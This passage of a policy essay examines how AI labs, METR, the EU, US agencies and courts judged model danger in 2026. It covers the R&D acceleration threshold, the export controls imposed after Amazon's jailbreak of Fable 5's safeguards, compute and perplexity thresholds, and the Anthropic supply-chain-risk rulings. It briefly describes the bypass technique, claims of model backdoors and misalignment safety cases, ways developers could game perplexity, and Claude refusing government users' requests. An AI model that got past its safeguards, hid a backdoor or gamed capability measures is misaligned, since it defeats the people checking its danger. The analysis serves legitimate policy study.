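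METR recommended that Anthropic let respondents give any percentage, or at least add an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)". It also recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and a description of how long each respondent had used the model. These changes would bring the survey closer to structured judgement. Anthropic could go further by asking the same people to forecast upcoming test results and giving more weight to the answers of those who forecast well, as in Cooke's method.

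Anthropic kept the staff survey for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. It also added excerpts from the model's work to the system card to illustrate how the model fell short of the company's own researchers. Excerpts are useful because outsiders can read them and dispute what they show, though the company chooses which ones to print.

### A threshold with a number in it

In July 2026 Anthropic changed the threshold from whether a model could do somebody's job to how fast the company was progressing. Cotra (2026) describes two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress in overall capabilities must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI doing the research rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

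Although moving a threshold when models are about to reach it looks bad, the new version was easier for outsiders to check. The old one had left the company with little to go on except its employees' opinions. The new one also addressed METR's objection that research could speed up dangerously without full automation.

In its public Risk Report that August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would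 have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was literally consistent with the estimate, but readers of that version alone could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best tests had saturated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

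By then, a small METR team had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models.

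Applying the numerical threshold still required judgement. Somebody had to choose the benchmarks and the earlier period for comparison, and reasonable choices gave results both above and below two. The headline figure was also an opinion, since Brinsa describes it as what most METR staff on the project judged likely. But the staff had detailed data and no model to sell, and they published the range.

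The wording of the threshold also mattered. In September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". If the pace had doubled and AI had caused 80 percent of the increase, then on the simplest calculation AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. The company would fall short of a threshold that requires the acceleration due to AI to reach 2×, but would meet one that requires the total to reach 2× with AI plausibly the main cause, as in Cotra's description. More data would not resolve this disagreement about what the threshold means.

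Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In a filing that week for a public share offering, Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it released Claude Mythos 5.2, having determined that the model had not triggered the threshold.

Mowshowitz rejected that determination because METR's assessment had appeared only days before. He tentatively accepted the company's finding on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. But he wrote that all of the company's risk findings were "a function of vibes". By his account, the company collects a lot of data, sees that the numbers have gone up, and decides whether they have gone up enough. He added that this usually leads to good decisions.

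METR had also written for the system card that Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though METR was uncertain. But these observations dated from September 23, nearly seven weeks before the release, and METR told readers to rely on its newer and better-informed assessment.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI faced a similar decision about cyberattacks in August 2026, but its threshold was easier to test. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI set out the conditions for its highest rating, Critical. A model is rated Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

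OpenAI first concluded, from test results "in addition to expert assessments", that it could not rule out this level of ability, and announced this the next day. Later, in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of November's GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI (2026) called the model its first to reach the Critical level.

A finding of "reached" is easier to check than one of "cannot rule out". A working exploit is good evidence of ability, and another expert can run it. Experts still have to judge how many systems count as "many" and whether an attack is new, but they can base that judgement on something the model has done. Anthropic's survey respondents had to imagine what Opus 4.6 might do with three more months of tools.

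### What outside reviewers could see and say

The evidence available to METR's reviewers varied widely across its 2026 reviews of Anthropic. METR's (2026) assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, relied mainly on material from the company: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days of access to the model for a few tests of its own. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the company's internal report alone. They expected different terms for later reviews.

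| Review | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| February Risk Report, automated research | Survey questions, summaries and private answers | Could veto or redact |
| Mythos 5.1 | Company's scores, questionnaire, one interview, brief testing | Could review and edit the text |
| August Risk Report, misalignment | Internal version of the report | Could veto or redact |
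| Acceleration of research, November | Eleven weeks with internal data, about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information |

The last of these had the best evidence, but the public could see little of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a serious reason, and for this danger it is also a safety reason. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence that were missing.

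Readers therefore have to trust METR, much as they had to trust Anthropic before. This is still progress, because METR has less to gain from a favorable finding, and it used its freedom to contradict the company on an important point. But a critic who thinks METR chose the wrong benchmarks can't rerun the analysis. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an external review of the Risk Report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that the trust had not done so for the August edition and thought it should next time.

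Anthropic has also made some of its reasoning easier to criticize by writing it as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. In the August report, Anthropic divided its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the seventh is that the company has considered the right threats. A critic can attack one claim and see which conclusions depend on it, which was impossible with a survey result alone.

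An argument like this still depends on judgement. Several of the claims are only that something is "somewhat unlikely" or "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and someone at the company decided that together they amount to a low risk. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is not an independent opinion.

### Why a company would ask its staff

Insiders' opinion differs from the common knowledge in *Thind* mainly because the insiders are real people who can be questioned. METR asked Anthropic who had changed their answers and why, and found a miscounted response. Anthropic's staff had also used the model, whereas most of the public know about such things only from the news. AP (2026), for example, summarized METR's November assessment in one sentence as showing that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year before. It left out the limitation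 to well-defined tasks, which METR's team thought important.

The developers have a reasonable case for relying on their staff. The old threshold described a job at Anthropic, and the people who do that job know best what it involves. They can also notice weaknesses that are hard to test for. Respondents to the Opus 4.6 survey thought that the model had enough "raw power" for much of the work, and some had seen it finish a week's task in less than a day with a little help. But it missed simple solutions, had trouble revising its plans and lost track of large bodies of code. A benchmark with one right answer per question would probably not have revealed these weaknesses. A survey also takes only days, while harder tests can take months to build.

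However, surveying more employees would not remove the sources of bias they share. They work with the same tools, hear the same internal discussions and are paid by a company that wants to release the model. Many presumably hold shares in the company. This does not mean that they lied, but it is a reason to ask outsiders the same questions and compare the answers.

How much this matters depends on what a yes would have required. Under the policy that applied to Opus 4.6, crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which the model already had, and a written argument that the company had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report covering similar material for Opus 4.6 on February 10. If Barnett was wrong about the need for a pause, a mistaken answer from the sixteen would have changed fairly little. A staff survey would be a much worse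 basis for a decision where a yes would bar the model's release, because the respondents would then have the most to lose by saying yes.

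## 2024 to 2026: governments decide which AI models are dangerous

A developer that rates its own model as dangerous usually adds safeguards and releases it anyway, but a government can take the model off the market. By 2026 the European Union and the United States were both deciding which models were dangerous. The EU acted under a published law, while the United States used private letters, a classified test and rules it refused to publish.

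### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm such as a biological incident, a major cyberattack or loss of control over the AI. Under Article 51, reproduced in *EU AI Act*, a model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators are to evaluate with suitable methods, including benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

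The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the procedure as of July 27, 2026, after the latest amendments to the Act. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The company may argue that its model is an exception, but the model stays in the category if the Commission finds the arguments inadequate.

The company therefore has the burden of proof. Failing certain tests once showed that a model wasn't dangerous, but the strongest models no longer fail them, so the presumption may be nearly impossible to rebut for those models. The right to rebut it is more useful to a company that used a lot of computation to train a mediocre model.

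The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces. They include the model's size, training data and computation, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and access to tools, and how many people and businesses use it. The Act sets a fixed number only for reach, presuming a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use the model.

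Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act institutionalizes uncertainty about these models instead of resolving it, by making systemic risk a flexible legal category. That is a fair description of Annex XIII, which doesn't specify how much weight the Commission should give each criterion. Two officials could both follow the law and reach different conclusions from the same file. The description fits the computation threshold less well, because the threshold is crude but clear enough.

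A company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only for "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. A company that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start would have to go to court instead. Six months is also a long time in an industry where Anthropic released two successors to Mythos 5 within five months.

The European Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets. As of early December 2026, it appears to have published no list and announced no designation. It could not enforce these rules until August 2, when it gained the power to demand information, test models itself and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Before fining a company, the Commission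 must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond with evidence. Nobody yet knows how the Commission would use Annex XIII in a disputed case.

### The June 2 order

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is above the threshold after consulting other security and technology officials. The order mentions only cyber dangers, so a model that could help make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would presumably not count.

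Agencies were to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". They also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a company could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. It also creates no right enforceable against the government, so a company that thought the NSA had misjudged its model would have no claim under the order itself.

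The NSA's test is a measurement, and it could be a good one, because the agency probably knows more than most evaluators about what a serious attack involves. But outsiders can't find out how often the test is wrong, and a developer can rerun only its own tests.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later the government restricted two models in a different way. On June 9, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter described in the first section. The letter required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

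Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a company at once, without public comment. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the letter's legal grounds. One was the department's power to require a license when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern. That standard depends as much on who might obtain a model as on what it can do. The law firm thought that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding some factual basis, but that a worldwide restriction on these grounds was unprecedented.

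The two sides agreed that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a major supplier of its computing power, had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. They disagreed about how much this mattered.

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes a post in which David Sacks, a presidential adviser, gave the government's version. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the barrier between the public model and the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls after he refused. Sacks based his account on conversations with people inside and outside the government, and he published no technical evidence.

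Anthropic replied the same day as the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

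Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the security company Luta Security, supported Anthropic. She had seen Amazon's findings and judged that the prompts were for defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the controls, though some may have done so only because they wanted to use the tool again.

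Anthropic's comparison is the best technical evidence that either side made public. If a small, older model can do the same thing, Amazon's demonstration gave an attacker nothing new. But the comparison doesn't rule out that the bypass could do more than Amazon had tried. Officials could reasonably have worried that Fable 5's safeguards had other flaws, and that they were holding back much stronger abilities than Haiku had. To settle that, somebody would have had to try the same technique on harder attacks and see where it stopped working. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the government never published its own finding on this.

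The White House may also have acted because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a report cited by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic answered that officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the bypass. If this was the real reason, the two sides were arguing in public about facts that hadn't led to the decision.

### How the controls ended

On June 26, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number at more than 100 US institutions. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Lutnick's letter didn't mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes some sense if the government was worried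 about who had access, since it knew who these users were.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. The Miami Herald (2026) quoted Lutnick's statement that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is odd because an order issued four weeks earlier had disclaimed licensing.

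According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see what technical finding supported the June 12 letter. But CAISI may have reached this view only after the letter, and Anthropic is not a neutral source. A person close to the company also told reporters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

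Part of the problem was that nobody had agreed on what makes a bypass serious. In June, Anthropic proposed scoring each bypass on four questions: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question but probably high on the third, since it took little more than asking. The proposal didn't explain how to combine the scores, so two officials could still disagree, though they would know which question they disagreed about.

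### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, without waiting for a letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. It said it was limiting the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI was reported on July 8 to have received "the green light" from the administration, and it launched the model publicly the next day. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites this episode as evidence for its title.

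The government doesn't seem to have published any finding that GPT-5.6 was dangerous, or said what changed in the twelve days before it allowed the launch. OpenAI had agreed to a request, so there was no order to contest. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary path (S&P Global), which was a fairly plain warning after the Anthropic episode.

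The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline and went through it with a group of companies on August 4. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present. Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models (those whose developers don't release the weights) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. Axios' sources said it doesn't clearly define either condition. Various officials share the review, which no single office runs.

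Leaving out open models is strange if the aim is to find the dangerous ones. A developer can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did within hours, but can't switch off copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The exclusion of open models may reflect a policy of encouraging them, or doubt that the government could restrict them after release, but it means the category isn't based on danger alone.

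Vague rules cause more trouble when only some companies have seen them. In September more than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covers. In November The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials were still withholding it.

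Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports of model test results while they carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

| Decision | Who decides | Evidence | Standard | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption | The threshold applies automatically; the Commission hears rebuttals | Training computation | More than 10^25 operations | The rule; a list is due |
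| EU designation | European Commission | Annex XIII criteria | Capabilities or impact equivalent to "high impact" | The criteria; a list is due |
| June 2 order | NSA director | Classified cyber tests | Unpublished threshold | The order |
| June 12 directive | Commerce secretary | Amazon's report and an undisclosed evaluation | "Unacceptable risk" of diversion | Press accounts of the letters, officials' remarks |
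| GPT-5.6 | Unnamed officials | OpenAI's preview of the models | None stated | OpenAI's announcement |
| August framework | Several officials | Up to 30 days' access to the model | State of the art and a security risk, not clearly defined | Leaks |

### Whether any of these was a common-knowledge decision

None of these decisions relied on common knowledge in the sense of *Thind*, because no official claimed to be applying what ordinary people believe about AI. Sacks came closest when he argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be anything but serious. That sounds like common sense, but it assumes that the bypass had given somebody a weapon, which was the point in dispute.

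The June 2 order provides for secret measurement, but it is less clear what the directive was based on. Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member pressed him on whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he said that the Commerce Department's assessment work was done elsewhere, and mentioned CAISI. So there may have been a secret test, but on the public evidence it looks more likely that officials received a report from an informant they trusted and formed their own impression of how serious it was. They could have been right to trust Amazon about the bypass and still have misjudged its importance.

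A flawed secret test will misjudge every model in the same way, and a reviewer with a security clearance could later find the flaw, whereas an official's impression can vary with the official and with how the official feels about the company. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over a Pentagon blacklisting, and the secretary of defense publicly celebrated the directive. Without a written standard, outsiders have trouble ruling out that the decision was retaliation, though these facts don't prove it was.

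If the government acts on tips from informants, it will restrict the models that somebody complains about, which may not be the most dangerous ones. The R Street Institute, which usually favors light regulation, objected that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and that the government had imposed no similar controls on that model. This is poor reliability as defined here, unless the government had a reason to treat Fable 5 differently, such as the stronger abilities behind its safeguards.

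In one respect, these decisions were harder to contest than the one against Thind. Justice Sutherland published his reasons, so scholars can still critique them. Anthropic had to guess at the reasons for the letter, and it could test Amazon's claims only because it obtained a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

### The case for speed and secrecy

The government has a serious case for acting quickly and saying little. If a hostile intelligence service is copying a model or using it to break into networks, the damage could continue throughout a month of public comment. Publishing a working bypass before the company has fixed it would help attackers. Publishing the questions in a cyber test would spoil the test and might show adversaries which attacks the government fears most. If officials acted because they had learned of Chinese access to Mythos, explaining this could have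 revealed how they knew.

Critics of the directive accept part of this. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with required disclosures and access to the courts. Anthropic also believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute and on technical grounds.

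Most of these arguments justify acting on June 12 before explaining why, but they are much weaker after June 30, when Anthropic had blocked the technique and described it in public. They are good reasons to hide test questions, but poor ones for hiding who decides, what counts as state of the art or how a company can respond, because an adversary learns very little from a definition. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal basis for the directive plausible but called the letter "standardless". The government could have published a standard without revealing any secrets.

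### Counting something instead

A fixed threshold avoids many of these problems. A company knows in advance whether its model exceeds it, and two officials with the same training records should reach the same answer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

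In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that make such thresholds look much less useful. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. On a straightforward reading, those models would not count as frontier models in California. They may still be above the EU's threshold, since Kaplan's figure is only an upper limit.

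He also wrote that better methods, more than extra computation, had driven recent progress. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that reaching the same level of ability takes a fifth as much computation each year as the year before. A model that took 10^26 operations in the first year would take 2 × 10^25 in the second and 4 × 10^24 in the third. The third-year model would be below the EU's threshold too, though it would be just as dangerous. Lawmakers could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would then cover many weak models along with the strong ones.

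Computation is also harder for outsiders to check than it seems. Competitors and journalists, unlike regulators, can't demand the records, and Kaplan said that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high.

OpenAI has suggested measuring ability more directly. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that their suggested yardstick was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the N words that actually came next, then

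perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in four, the perplexity falls to 4. Calculating perplexity requires no judgment once everyone has agreed on the text and on how to divide it into words or parts of words. Different models divide text differently.

Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate, but he objected, among other things, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. For example, if a model gives the correct word a probability of 50 percent and no other word more than 10 percent, its developer could flatten the probabilities so that the correct word gets 25 percent and remains the most likely. Perplexity would double from 2 to 4, making the model look much weaker, although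 it would still choose the same word.

He also thought the measure would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Such training can presumably make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a company close to the limit would have a reason to do more of it. Kaplan works for a competitor that the limits would restrict, but his technical objections don't depend on his trustworthiness.

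Both numbers are a little like the rust on the footbridges in the first section, because everybody can agree on the reading and still be wrong about the danger. Once the law relies on a number, companies also have a reason to manage it. The numbers work better as a reason to examine a model than as a verdict on it. The EU's Act allows for this, because a company can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. In either case, the Commission would have to decide what the model can do using the same benchmarks that are now too easy for the strongest models.

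## From August 2026: challenging a judgement-based finding in court

The European Commission has not yet decided a disputed case, and the export controls on Anthropic's models ended after eighteen days. But in 2026 two US courts reached opposite results on another government finding about Anthropic, one that relied heavily on officials' opinion of the company.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms barred the military from using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons pick and attack targets without a human decision. In fall 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave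 Anthropic three days to agree. It refused, and he announced on social media that he was having the company designated a "Supply-Chain Risk to National Security".

Hegseth made the formal findings on March 3 under two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or otherwise subvert it. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, has a similar list but covers "any person" and ends with "otherwise manipulate". Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review findings under § 4713, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

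### San Francisco rejects the finding

Judge Rita Lin ruled on the § 3252 finding on August 27, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department's entire rationale was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth's announcement. He warned that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors or might degrade over time, and that Anthropic might disable it during a military operation.

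Anthropic could answer these claims with evidence. It explained that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and that an installed model doesn't change on its own. The department and its contractors test each new model before using it. The government rebutted none of this. In a March 17 declaration, Michael still thought it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off. A week later he discussed only the risk from future updates, and the government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

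The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had become increasingly hostile in the press. Lin replied that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or insisting on contract terms. She accepted that she owed the government deference on national security, but "even according maximum deference" she found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its model.

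She also thought the stated reasons were a pretext. The day after the formal finding, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close here" on a new contract. As an alternative to the designation, Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude. Lin cited news reports that the NSA and NASA began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

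Anthropic had refuted the backdoor claim with facts about its software. It could refute the claim of distrust only by showing from the officials' own conduct that they did not believe it. This worked because Michael had sent a revealing email and Hegseth had publicly denounced the company for its "sanctimonious rhetoric". The claim would have been much harder to refute if the officials had been more discreet.

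Lin held that the finding was arbitrary and capricious, went beyond the statute, and violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The department had also skipped its own safeguards. Its regulations required the under secretary for intelligence, not the official negotiating the contract, to assess the risk. Hegseth had to determine in writing that no milder measure would work, but he asserted this without discussing any alternatives.

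Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed a brief for the government in the other case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin left the department free to do, but a weaker reason to call the supplier a likely saboteur.

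### Washington upholds it

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the § 4713 finding by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for the finding. His reasons were that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the department unsure that Claude would perform when needed.

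Lin had considered incidents of this kind and gave them little weight. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had received some refusals in 2025 because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with it on a fix. She described the dispute over a military operation as amounting to an Anthropic executive's remark to a software vendor. Amodei, the chief executive, then confirmed that the company had no objection.

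The courts disagreed more about what the government had to prove than about these events. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, reports that the majority read "manipulate" in the statute as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Under these definitions, only Anthropic's actions mattered, whatever its motive. A company that builds limits into its model is controlling it and declining to allow some uses, and Anthropic openly admitted doing both.

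Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor able to enforce a restriction the department considered unreasonable would certainly be a manipulator, not just possibly one. Henderson's reading seems better, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and the majority's definition would cover a great deal of ordinary licensed software. The majority does have some support in the wording, since "maliciously" modifies only one verb in the list and the statute covers "any person".

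The majority also invoked the need for "more deference" on national security assessments. In April, when the court refused to suspend the finding during the case, it had been reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges expressed the same idea in their September opinion, writing that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

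At the May hearing, Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao had called it a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Both descriptions are fair, but they apply to every large AI model. A finding based on them alone would repeat OSHA's mistake in the Benzene case.

The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same chronology. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without suffering for it. The department had given it a contract worth up to $200 million and acted only when the negotiations failed, so the majority concluded that the cause was the contract, not the company's speech. Lin concluded that the cause was the speech,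 because the restrictions in the contract had been in place for two years without troubling anyone, and nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. Either inference is reasonable, and a judge who relies on officials' motives will often face this sort of choice.

They also disagreed about procedure. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received notice of the finding on March 4 but didn't receive the written determination until March 19. Lin held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer before the finding took effect. The majority in Washington thought prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the finding afterward were enough.

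The differences between the statutes explain only part of the conflict. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", but both courts were reviewing the same department's distrust of the same company, and one found it baseless while the other found it amply supported.

Neither ruling is final in practice. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, since it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government had also appealed Lin's preliminary order from March, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

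Neither court reviewed a dangerous-capability evaluation. The department never argued that Claude was too capable, and Hegseth had praised its "exquisite capabilities". The closest thing to an evaluation was the testing that the department and its contractors do before installing a model, comparing its answers with baselines and human responses. Nobody explained in the record why this testing would miss a hidden bias. In *Thind*, Justice Sutherland at least examined the science before rejecting it, whereas these officials had a test and did not rely on it. The rulings are therefore only indirect evidence of how a court would treat a capability finding, and mainly show how much an official's opinion can support when national security is involved.

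### Findings that are harder to challenge

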